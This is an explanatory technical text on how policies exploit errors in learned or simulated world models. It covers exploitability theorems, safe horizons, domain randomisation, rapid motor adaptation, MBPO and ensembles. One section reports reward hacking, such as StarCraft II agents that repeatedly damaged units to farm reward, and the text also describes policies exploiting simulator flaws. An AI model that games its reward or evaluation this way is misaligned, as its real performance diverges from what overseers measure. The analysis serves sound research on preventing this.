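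Whether a simulator is exploitable depends on how it ranks policies, not on the size of their scores. The invented mug policies A, B and C rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot, so the simulator isn't exploitable on this set, even though A's simulated score is 30 points too high. Adding a fourth policy that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 40% on the robot would make the simulator exploitable, because that policy does better than A in simulation, where A succeeds 90% of the time, but worse on the robot, where A succeeds 60% of the time.

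The main theorem shows that exploitation is almost unavoidable in large sets of policies. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial models that are not equivalent are exploitable. A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, as the Take Cover model nearly did at its lowest temperature. Two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

A policy can be written as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set of policies contains an open set if, for at least one of its members, it includes every policy that results from changing these probabilities slightly, in any combination. This is true of the set of all policies, the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting the choice to good or nearly deterministic policies therefore doesn't remove the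 problem.

The assumptions already imply part of the conclusion, since two models that aren't equivalent must rank some policies differently. The theorem adds that the models can't differ only on ties, where one gives two policies the same return and the other doesn't. Its proof shows that every open set, however small, contains a true reversal.

With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so it varies smoothly. At each policy, the proof compares the direction of change that raises the real return fastest with the direction that raises the model's return fastest. If these differ, some small change raises the return in the model and lowers it in the real world, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, the algebraic form of the returns implies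 that both returns rank all policies in the same order, so the models are equivalent.

A reversal can exist without doing much harm. Suppose the two directions are 10 degrees apart. In the plane that contains them, only 10 of the 360 degrees of possible changes raise the model's return while lowering the real one. A training step in the model's best direction still raises the real return at 98% of the maximum rate. The risk grows as the policy approaches the model's optimum, where the two directions can differ by more than 90 degrees. Every further step in the model's direction then lowers the real return.

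The theorem also doesn't cover many practical policies. A network with fewer weights than there are probabilities to set can't produce every small combination of changes to those probabilities, so the policies it can represent contain no open set. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had 1,088 weights, far fewer than the game's possible states. It still found an exploit, so a small network isn't necessarily safe just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

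### The link to reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy gets a high score because of a flaw in the reward rule. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to fight in the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units, some of which can regrow their shields. The agents learned to repeatedly damage a unit and let its shield recover instead of destroying it. The game's rules worked as intended, so the flaw was in the reward.

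In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already defined hacking as a pair of policies that two reward functions, rather than two transition models, rank in opposite orders. They proved the corresponding theorem for open sets of policies. Under their definition, one such pair is enough to make two reward functions hackable, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as particularly strict.

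Their proof doesn't carry over to transition models. A policy's return can be written as

J = Σ R(s, a) × N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Changing the reward R leaves the visits N alone, so the return changes in proportion. Changing the transition probabilities alters where the policy goes at every later step, and the return then responds in a more complicated way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore builds its proof on the slopes of the return, which covers both cases and yields the theorem of Skalse and his colleagues as a by-product.

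Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Given a reversed pair, we can define a new reward for each state and action as the number of visits by π′ in the real world minus the number by π. Under this reward π′ beats π, although π is better under the true one. However, some cases of reward hacking can't be turned into model exploitation. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing the left button and another rewards pressing the right, wherever the robot is. These two rewards are hackable, since the best policy for one is the worst for the other. But an error about where the robot goes next can't reverse the order of two policies here, because the return depends only on which button the robot presses.

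The parallel also fails for finite sets of policies, such as a shortlist of ten. Skalse and his colleagues proved that there is almost always an imperfect substitute for the true reward that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies, and the 2026 paper added a missing condition to their result. No such guarantee exists for transition models. The counterexample has three policies and two states. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the policy that picks the rewarded action in both states earns the maximum, the policy that picks it in neither earns nothing, and the policy that picks it only in the first state earns an amount in between.

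All models therefore agree about the three policies on this shortlist, so no imperfect but safe model ranks them differently. This is enough to disprove the general guarantee, but it doesn't show that shortlists are dangerous, because no wrong model could mislead anyone about these policies. It remains an open question which conditions would make shortlists safe.

### A safe horizon

Very small reversals hardly matter, so the paper also defines a weaker condition. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has a gap of more than ε in the real world and a gap of more than ε the other way in the model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's and the real probabilities in any state and for any action. Then no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

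H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and H is 101 steps. For an arm that acts twenty times a second, these horizons last about half a second and five seconds. Making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold.

This square-root growth comes partly from holding the tolerance ε at 1 while the largest possible return rises from 11 to 101. If ε is instead a tenth of the largest possible return, the safe horizon is 12 steps for the first model and about 1,110 for the second.

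The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose the real returns of π and π′ are 8 and 6.5, and the model's are 7 and 8.5. The real gap is 1.5 in favour of π, and the model's gap is 1.5 in favour of π′. The model is therefore 1 too low for π and 2 too high for π′, and these two errors add up to the sum of the two gaps, 3. In general,

[J_real(π) − J_real(π′)] + [J_model(π′) − J_model(π)] = [J_real(π) − J_model(π)] + [J_model(π′) − J_real(π′)]

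If both gaps on the left are larger than ε, the right side is larger than 2ε, so the model must be wrong by more than ε about at least one policy. Lobel and Parr's bound limits that error. With exact rewards and h for the effective horizon, it becomes

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula for H.

No better formula is possible without further assumptions. To see why, suppose the robot in Lobel and Parr's example, which earns 1 at every step while it holds the mug, can choose between two grips. In reality, the first grip never fails and the second drops the mug with probability δ at each step, but the model has these the other way round. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11 steps, the first grip earns 11 in reality and the second earns 10, while the model predicts 10 for the first and 11 for the second.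 Any longer horizon makes the reversal larger than 1.

Most models are far from this worst case. The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals in four small examples, each with three states and a largest possible return of 10. In one, δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, while in another, δ was 0.64 and the largest reversal was 4.35. The bound was above 8 for both, and the model that was less accurate by this measure had the smaller reversal.

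The guarantee is also hard to use. It requires knowing the model's largest error over all states, including those no sensible policy would visit, and nobody can measure this for a real robot. A model that always places the mug one millimetre off has a δ of 1, so the safe horizon is 1 + ε, or two steps when ε is 1. The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions and assumes the agent observes the full state, which excludes a policy that acts on camera images.

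Ruling out ε-exploitation doesn't by itself limit regret. The definition only covers pairs of policies in which one is much better in the model and much worse in reality, so it excludes pairs in which one is slightly better in the model but much worse in reality. The simulation lemma covers those pairs. Within the safe horizon, the policy that is best in the model falls short of the policy that is best in reality by at most 2ε.

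### Planner overfitting and shorter horizons

A learned model adds another reason to keep the horizon short, because its errors depend on how much data it was trained on. Suppose a robot can slide the mug along any of 20 narrow routes, each of which works 80% of the time, or take a slower route that works 90% of the time. The model is trained on thousands of recordings of the slow route but only ten of each narrow one. Each narrow route has an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten recordings, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 does. The model then predicts certain success on that route, and the planner chooses it even though the slow route is better. With 100 recordings of each narrow route, the chance that any of them looks better than the slow route falls to about 5%.

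Planner overfitting occurs when a planner picks up accidental patterns in the model, much as a network can memorise the noise in its training data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits Jiang and three colleagues (2015) with the first formal account, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They showed that when data is scarce, an agent should plan with a shorter effective horizon than the one used to evaluate it.

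At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so errors in the transition probabilities can't affect the choice of action. A longer horizon makes the choice depend on more predictions, so more policies can rank first because of an error in their favour. But a shorter horizon gives delayed rewards less weight. In the mug task, a reward three seconds (60 steps) away has a weight of 0.55 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.002 at γ = 0.9. At the lower value, the mug's arrival on the shelf adds so little to the return that a tiny error in an earlier reward can outweigh it. The horizon that best balances these two effects gets longer as the amount of data grows.

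### A small gap in practice

Some systems show little sign of exploiting their model's errors. The method in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) plans by taking a few action sequences from a policy and adjusting each one in the direction that most increases its predicted return. Predicted and actual returns were close when Spieler and Behnke checked a version of the method on Acrobot Swingup, in which a simulated two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, even though such adjustments would seem an efficient way to find a model's errors. The check covered three training runs, with ten test episodes each.

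Spieler and Behnke suggest that errors stayed small because the prediction horizon was short, at 15 steps, and the planner replanned at every step. The planner also adjusted only five candidates, once each, which leaves little room for selection. The training program kept adding the agent's own experience to the model's data, so if the policy moved into a situation that the model got wrong, the next round of training could correct the model there. Ha and Schmidhuber's model could not be corrected this way because it learned only from games played at random.

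The result concerns one task, and Spieler and Behnke warn that the model may be less accurate on others. A policy can also perform poorly even when its predicted return is close to its actual return, as with this version of the method, which averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on Acrobot Swingup.

Their other experiments gave more mixed results. Planning further ahead or adjusting the actions more often sometimes lowered the real score, which they think may be due to model errors. They examined TD-MPC2's estimates of the return beyond its three-step planning horizon on Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog with 38 controls has to run. The estimates were too high early in training, as the selection effect would suggest, but too low by the end. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the cause may be more complicated than a steady tendency to overestimate.

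## Training across many simulated worlds

A policy learns to rely on a simulator's error because the error is the same in every episode. Domain randomisation trains one policy in many variants of a simulator, each with its own friction, masses and delays. A grip that works at only one wrong friction value then fails in most of the variants, so it earns less reward. The policy can still exploit errors that all the variants share.

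### The algorithm

Engineers choose a list of simulator parameters ξ and a probability distribution ν over their values. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw values for ξ from ν and set the simulator to them.
2. Run the policy for one episode and record the rewards.
3. Do the same for thousands of other draws, usually in parallel.
4. Update the policy to raise the average return over all these episodes.

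*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the objective as

maximise over π: average of J_ξ(π), with ξ drawn from ν

where J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return in the simulator with parameters ξ. The policy usually doesn't receive ξ as an input, so it has to cope with all the variants using only its sensors.

The same method works for images. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's work with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand. The vision network that tracked the cube learned only from simulated images. Without randomisation, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, about as bad as random guessing. When the researchers varied the lighting, camera positions and textures, the error was 6.5 degrees in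 simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

### Braking on an unknown floor

Suppose a wheeled robot moving at 2 m/s has to stop at a line. Its brakes are either off or locked, so the policy chooses only how far from the line to apply them. The robot needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the friction and g = 9.8 m/s². The table compares a policy trained only at a friction of 0.5 with a fixed rule that is safe on all three floors.

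| Friction | Distance needed | Brakes 0.41 m before the line | Brakes 0.68 m before the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 0.27 m past the line | at the line |
| 0.5 | 0.41 m | at the line | 0.27 m short |
| 0.7 | 0.29 m | 0.12 m short | 0.39 m short |

The braking distance a robot learns under domain randomisation depends on the reward and on how often each floor appears in training. Suppose the penalty is 1 per metre short of the line and 10 per metre past it. If the three floors are equally common, the average penalty is 0.95 for braking at 0.41 metres and 0.22 for braking at 0.68 metres, so the robot learns the longer distance. If the slippery floor appears in only 2% of draws, the averages are 0.11 and 0.32, and the robot learns to brake at 0.41 metres. It then crosses the line by 27 centimetres on every slippery floor.

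### The worst case instead of the average

A robust Markov decision process has no distribution over the simulator's variants. It has a set U of possible transition models, and it scores a policy by its return in the worst of them:

maximise over π: the smallest J_P(π) for any P in U

With the same penalties, the best rule under this objective is to brake 0.645 metres before the line. The robot then goes 3.5 centimetres too far on the slippery floor and stops 35 centimetres short on the grippy one, and the penalty is 0.35 in both cases. The rule stays the same however rare the slippery floor is. This protects the robot against a rare floor, but it also lets one implausible model in U determine the whole policy.

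Most exact algorithms for this problem let the worst model differ from one state to the next. This makes the computation manageable but the policy more cautious than necessary, because a real floor is seldom slippery exactly where that does the most harm. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a related but more practical method, adversarial training, in which a second agent learns to apply the disturbances that most destabilise the robot.

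The two objectives become more similar when failure produces an extremely large loss. If a controller makes the robot unstable on one variant, so that its errors grow without limit, the loss on that variant is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Average-case training must then avoid instability on every variant it draws with positive probability.

### Policies that adapt as they move

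A robot that could measure the floor's friction wouldn't need a compromise. Suppose it taps its brakes for a tenth of a second well before the line and then returns to 2 m/s. The tap slows it by 0.29 m/s on the slippery floor, 0.49 on the middle one and 0.69 on the grippy one. A policy that remembers the drop in speed can estimate the friction and brake at the right distance. If it estimates 0.33 on the slippery floor instead of 0.3, the robot overshoots by 6 centimetres, compared with 27 under the policy trained only at 0.5. A policy that receives only the present speed and position can't use the test, because once the robot is back at 2 m/s, those readings don't show which floor it is on.

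Each step a legged robot takes gives information about the ground and the load, because both affect how the leg's actual movement differs from the commanded one. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this information in a method called rapid motor adaptation, described in *RMA*, and tested it on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms.

Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, a teacher receives 17 numbers that no real robot could know directly, including friction, payload, motor strength and the height of the ground. An encoder compresses them into a code of eight numbers, and reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with a walking policy that uses the code. In the second phase, a student network learns to predict the code from the last half second of joint readings and commands. The simulator supplies the correct code, so this is ordinary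 supervised learning with the loss

‖ẑ − z‖²

where z is the teacher's code and ẑ is the student's estimate. The student's own estimates control the simulated robot while these data are collected. If the teacher's code did so instead, the student would see only good walking and would have no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On the real robot, the student updates the code ten times a second and the walking policy acts a hundred times a second.

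Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, using three training runs and 1,000 episodes per run. The test conditions changed more often than the training conditions and covered slightly wider ranges.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher with the true hidden parameters | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Plain domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Student that estimates the 17 numbers themselves | 56.5% |
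| Walking policy without the student | 52.1% |

The student closed about four fifths of the gap between plain randomisation and the teacher. Estimating the physical parameters did worse than estimating the code, probably because some parameters, like the mass and friction of the pushed block, have the same effect on the robot's motion. The code doesn't need to separate them because it only has to lead to the right action.

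On the real A1, the method succeeded in 80% of trials when stepping down 15 centimetres and in all trials on foam and a mattress, usually with five trials per method. It succeeded in 90% of runs across an oily patch and in 70% of trials on outdoor stairs. Kumar and colleagues didn't run the plainly randomised policy on the robot, so they measured their method's advantage over it only in simulation. On the robot, they compared their method with the manufacturer's controller and with the walking policy without its student, which is a weak comparison because that policy had learned to depend on the code.

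The walking policy also trains with perfect codes but receives imperfect ones on the robot. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a third phase, in which the walking policy trains further using the student's estimates. Without training on the real robot, the resulting policy let Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, walk on foam and slippery ground and tow loads.

A separate student isn't essential. The policy for OpenAI's hand used a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next and can learn to store what it infers about the hand and the cube. Only the network that estimated returns during training received the simulator's exact state.

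### Choosing the ranges

Engineers often set the ranges by hand, starting from measurements of the robot and adding a margin for error. If the ranges are too narrow, they may not include the real robot's values, and if they are too wide, the policy may never learn the task.

Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges for the hand. Their algorithm starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. From time to time it fixes one parameter at an end of its range, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it widens the range there if their average is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. The policy therefore keeps training on variants near the limit of its ability.

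They measured the effect on a simpler task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row. They tested each policy in 500 simulated trials and 10 on the real hand.

| Ranges used in training | Average targets reached, simulation | Average targets reached, real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
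| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-set and large automatic ranges, because both policies trained for about 14 days with the same settings. They scored almost equally in simulation, but the policy with automatic ranges reached about five times as many targets on the real hand. The standard errors were 1.1 and 3.6, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The policies with the two widest ranges also trained for longer and on more computers, so their scores don't measure the effect of width alone.

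Starting with narrow ranges also made training faster. When the researchers trained policies from scratch with the wider ranges fixed from the start, the policies learned more slowly the wider the ranges were.

For the Rubik's cube, standard software computed the moves and the hand only had to carry them out. The best policy solved fully scrambled cubes in 20% of its trials and half-scrambled ones in 60%, with sensors inside the cube measuring the angles of its faces. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

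A third approach fits the distribution ν to recordings of the real robot, so that training draws only parameter values consistent with those recordings. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work on choosing parameter ranges from a fixed set of recordings, partly to compensate for effects missing from the simulator. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies this approach mathematically.

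### Legged robots in 2026

Researchers still train legged robots this way. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which trains a robot to explore mazes, randomises the robot's mass, foot size, joint friction and motor strength, as well as gravity, ground friction and delays. It also shifts the robot's estimate of its own position by up to 20 centimetres, delays its ground measurements by up to 60 milliseconds and pushes the robot at up to 0.3 m/s. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trains a four-legged robot in 4,096 simulations at once on one graphics card, randomising foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1. Even with randomisation, transfer was difficult until the researchers added a learned motor model.

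High success rates in simulation don't establish that a policy will transfer to a real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) also applies its training method to a simulated ANYmal, the four-legged robot whose motors Hwangbo and colleagues modelled with a network. It succeeded in more than 95% of runs at the hardest level of 8 of the 12 obstacle courses, averaged over 1,000 runs, and in 81% of runs down part of a copied mountain trail. The researchers don't expect these policies to work on the real ANYmal without further training, because they didn't try to tune the rewards that shape its style of movement.

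### When randomisation provably transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that a policy trained only in simulation can come close to the best real policy. In their simplest setting, the simulator has M variants, one of which matches the real world exactly. Each training episode uses one of the M at random, and the policy may base its actions on everything that has happened in the episode. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return, and they bound its regret over an episode of H steps. (They call the regret the "sim-to-real gap".)

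If some policy has regret of at most C in each of the M variants, the randomised policy has average regret of at most C, because it has the highest average return. Regret is never negative, so the randomised policy's regret in the variant that matches the real world can't exceed its total regret across all variants, which is at most MC. The remaining step is to show that such a policy exists.

One such policy tests which variant it is in and then acts as well as possible for the rest of the episode, as the braking robot does with its tap. This works if every pair of variants differs clearly in the result of at least one action. The regret then grows only as a power of log H. If some variants are too similar to tell apart, Chen and colleagues use a policy that keeps learning as it acts, and the bound becomes

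regret ≤ constant × D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits the average number of steps that the best route between any two states takes. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long has at most twice the total regret, so the regret per step halves. They also show that for some sets of variants every policy has a regret of at least a constant times √(DMH), so growth with √H is unavoidable in general.

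This result requires a policy with memory. Without memory, the policy can't learn which variant it is in, so in the worst case it makes the same mistake at every step and its regret grows in proportion to H. The result also requires the limit D, which means the agent can recover from any mistake. This condition fails if, for example, a robot can fall and be unable to get up, or can break a mug. Regret can then again grow in proportion to H.

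Real parameters vary continuously, so training never draws the exact real values. The bound then has the form

regret ≤ C/p + Lε

where p is the probability of drawing a variant within a distance ε of the real world, and L measures how quickly the policy's return changes between such variants. Suppose 10% of a parameter's range counts as close to its real value. With one such parameter, C is multiplied by 10, and with three independent ones by 1,000. This favours narrow ranges, whereas Akkaya and colleagues got better transfer from wide ones. The two findings don't contradict each other. The formula is an upper limit and assumes that the real world is among the variants, while the real hand surely had effects that no setting of the simulator reproduced.

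### A linear system

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a simpler problem in which they can measure how much data helps. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the state and action. Engineers first estimate the unknown coefficients from N experiments. They can then treat the estimate as exact, minimise the worst-case cost over all plausible coefficients, or minimise the average cost over them, which is domain randomisation.

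One of their examples has a single state x, with

next x = 1.05x + u + noise

where u is the action. Suppose the engineers estimate the coefficient as 1.01 instead of 1.05. If actions are expensive, the controller that is best for the estimate sets u = −0.0424x. In the real system this multiplies x by about 1.008 at every step, so the state grows without limit, although the estimate was only 4% too low. A controller designed for the worst case over a range that includes 1.05 keeps the state under control.

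With plenty of data, the cost above the optimum falls in proportion to 1/N for all three methods. Domain randomisation matches the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, if it draws coefficients evenly from a region that shrinks as the estimate improves. The worst-case method has a larger bound, though Fujinami and colleagues haven't proved that it must do worse. In their simulations, domain randomisation and the worst-case method both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than the method that trusted the estimate. They proved that the worst-case method can have this advantage, but have no such proof for domain randomisation. Their proof for domain randomisation requires more data than their proof for trusting the estimate.

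They also had no guarantee that their algorithm for domain randomisation finds the best controller. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that a different algorithm keeps the sampled systems stable and lowers the average cost at every step, and that it reaches the best controller under a further condition. All this theory assumes that the real system is linear and only its coefficients are unknown. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when the form of the model is wrong, although robustness to wrong models is a main reason roboticists use domain randomisation.

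### Objections and replies

A common complaint is that randomised policies are too cautious. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review, describes the learned behaviour as an average solution that isn't tailored to the particular robot and environment. In simulated tests by Kumar and colleagues, the randomised policy without adaptation covered 1.13 metres on average, the teacher 1.35, and their adaptive method 1.34, so adaptation removed nearly all of the loss. But a robot can adapt only if it gets evidence about the hidden parameter before making the decision that depends on it. If it can't test its brakes before reaching the line, it still has to choose a compromise.

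Randomisation also gives no guarantee against effects outside its ranges or effects that the simulator leaves out. Varying motor strength by 10% covers a small loss of battery voltage but not a large one, and changing a rigid floor's friction does not make it soft. Some policies work anyway. The A1 trained with payloads of up to 6 kilograms but carried 12, and it walked on sand and mud although its simulator had only firm ground. The student may have matched these surfaces to simulated conditions that call for similar movements. Akkaya and colleagues prepared the hand for unknown effects by letting networks with random weights disturb it during training. Engineers cannot predict from these successes which new effect will make a policy fail.

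Engineers often choose the ranges after watching earlier policies fail on the real robot, which complicates the claim that such policies transfer "zero-shot", with no training on that robot. The general recipe given by Aljalbout and colleagues ends with adjusting the simulation according to real performance and retraining. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoid robots learned movements that caused no trouble in simulation, but on real ground their stiff ankles made them stumble often. In response, the researchers added random bumps to the simulated floor and trained the final policy without real data. They introduced the bumps halfway through training so that the robots could first learn the intended style of movement.

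Ranges tuned in this way can also go out of date. OpenAI's earlier policy for turning the block, which took months of manual tuning, had averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues reran it after changes to the hand and its surroundings, it averaged 4.0.

Automatic widening reduces the need for such tuning, but engineers still have to decide which parameters to vary and what performance is good enough. The hand's simulator also began from measurements of the real hand. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts the policies of legged robots in a model of their dynamics learned from real data. This can address effects that nobody thought to randomise, but it exposes the policy to that model's errors.

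## Limiting how far a policy relies on a learned model

A learned model doesn't come with the list of quantities to vary that domain randomisation needs, so engineers instead limit how much the policy's training or planning depends on the model's predictions. Their options depend largely on whether the agent can still collect new data.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO keeps the model's rollouts short without shortening the task itself. The agent records its experience in the real environment, and the training program periodically fits a model to all of it. The program then picks recorded states at random, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each one, and updates the policy on these simulated steps.

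A short rollout covers only a small part of the task, so MBPO also needs an estimate of the return after the rollout ends. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that trains a second network, Q(s, a), to estimate the return after action a in state s. One rollout might cover the arm closing its fingers and another the arm reaching the shelf. Q links the two by estimating, at the end of the first, the return from the rest of the task.

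The researchers proved a bound on how far the real return can fall below the return that this scheme predicts. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the new policy's choices and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the model's error on the old policy's states, measured the same way, and r_max the largest reward. With its terms collected, the bound is

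real return ≥ predicted return − 2r_max [γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + 2ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)]

The first term shrinks as k grows, because a longer rollout follows the new policy for more steps. The last term grows, because every simulated step adds error. One extra step lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1−γ) and raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ). The increase is always larger than the decrease, so the bound is tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

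The 2ε_π in the last term allows for the model being less accurate on the new policy's states. To see whether such a large allowance was necessary, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, went on improving the policy, and measured the model's error along the way. The error grew as the policy changed, but it grew more slowly when the model had more data. If ε′ is the error on the new policy's states, the expression in brackets becomes

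γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε′/(1−γ)

An extra model step now helps as long as ε′ is less than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.09, the best rollout length is 11 steps. This explains why a few steps can be better than none, but the bound guarantees very little. For rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a shortfall of 2,000 without the model and 1,989 with 11 steps, both far more than the largest possible return of 100.

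The experiments are better evidence. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as SAC after 3 million. Giving SAC a similar number of updates without the model's data sped it up only slightly, so most of the gain came from the model's data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

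Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. Predicted and real returns on Hopper were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. Their method saves real experience by doing more computation, with 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC according to *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020).

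Using a fixed rollout length assumes that the model is equally accurate everywhere. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the recorded data determine both where the model is accurate and where its rollouts start, and that longer rollouts can move further from that data. Its method adapts the rollouts to an estimate of the model's uncertainty, so it needs a way to detect doubtful predictions.

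### Several models trained on the same data

A single network gives a prediction for any input, however unlike its training data. The usual way to detect such inputs is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on different random samples of the same data. The networks make similar predictions where the data is plentiful but extrapolate differently where it is sparse, so their disagreement is a sign that the model lacks data.

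*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a method that plans with such an ensemble. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state instead of a single value. The width of the curve represents randomness in the world that more data would not remove, such as a mug bouncing differently each time. Disagreement between the networks' curves represents uncertainty that more data could remove.

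*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes how PETS chooses an action. A planner searches over sequences of actions. It tests each sequence on many copies of the current state, using the networks to predict a probability distribution for each next state and sampling from it. It then compares the sequences by their average predicted reward. Suppose one sequence scores 100 in one network and 0 in the other four, while another scores 60 in all five. The averages are 20 and 60, so the planner rejects the first sequence, which scores well only because of one network's error. This resembles domain randomisation, with the networks in place of simulator variants.

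Chua and colleagues reported in 2018 that PETS matched the final performance of model-free methods on several tasks. On the simulated half-cheetah, it needed 8 times less experience than SAC and 125 times less than PPO, another model-free algorithm. MBPO uses the same kind of ensemble and picks one of its networks at random for each simulated step.

Averaging scores across networks doesn't make a planner avoid risk, though. An action sequence that scores 100 in four networks and 0 in the fifth averages 80, so the planner picks it over one that scores 60 in all five. Whether that is a good choice depends on how bad the outcome would be if the fifth network's prediction is correct.

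### Replanning after every real step

PETS is a form of model-predictive control, so it makes a new plan after every action. Suppose a mug is 100 millimetres from its target, and the model predicts that each push moves it 10 millimetres, but a push really moves it 8. A fixed plan of ten pushes leaves the mug 20 millimetres short. A planner that observes the mug after every push adds two more pushes, which leaves it 4 millimetres short.

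Replanning corrects the starting state of each plan but not the model. If the model of a maze is missing a wall, the planner directs the agent into the wall, the agent doesn't move, and the planner produces the same plan again. This can repeat forever. Replanning also takes time. If a robot has to act twenty times a second, each search has to finish within 50 milliseconds.

The planner in TD-MPC2, a widely used world-model method, evaluates its model 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 times for each action. The planner that Spieler and Behnke published in 2026 needs only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 evaluations, because it adjusts a few sequences proposed by a policy instead of sampling hundreds. It also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from a plan's score for each step and for the final state. To compute each penalty, it multiplies the average of several Q networks' estimates by their standard deviation and by 0.01.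 If the estimates at one step average 100 and have a standard deviation of 5, the penalty for that step is 5. The formula works only with positive returns, because a negative average would turn the penalty into a bonus for disagreement between the networks.

On 24 simulated control tasks, this planner had the best overall results when it started from a strong policy. The comparison included SAC, TD-MPC2 and Dreamer-v3, which trains a policy in a world model and doesn't plan when it acts.

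### New data from the current policy

If the training program adds the planner's failed move to the recordings and retrains, the next model can include the wall that was missing from the old one. A policy that exploits a model's error visits the place where the model is wrong, so running the policy in the real environment produces the recordings most useful for correcting the model. In terms of the simulation lemma, data from the current policy bring the coverage ratio C back towards 1.

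Retraining the model on recordings of the policy's behavior works well for errors that make a bad action look good, but poorly for errors that make a good action look bad. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the mug will always fall if gripped by its handle. The policy then avoids the handle, so no recording shows that the grip works, and retraining doesn't correct the error.

R-MAX, a 2002 algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, deals with this by using optimistic estimates. Until the agent has tried an action in a state at least K times, the model assigns it the largest possible reward and predicts that the state won't change. This leads the policy to try those actions, and after K tries the model uses the recorded averages instead. R-MAX keeps a separate count for every state and action, which is impossible with camera images. An alternative in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*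 (2025) builds on PETS and first sends the agent to the states where the ensemble's predictions vary most.

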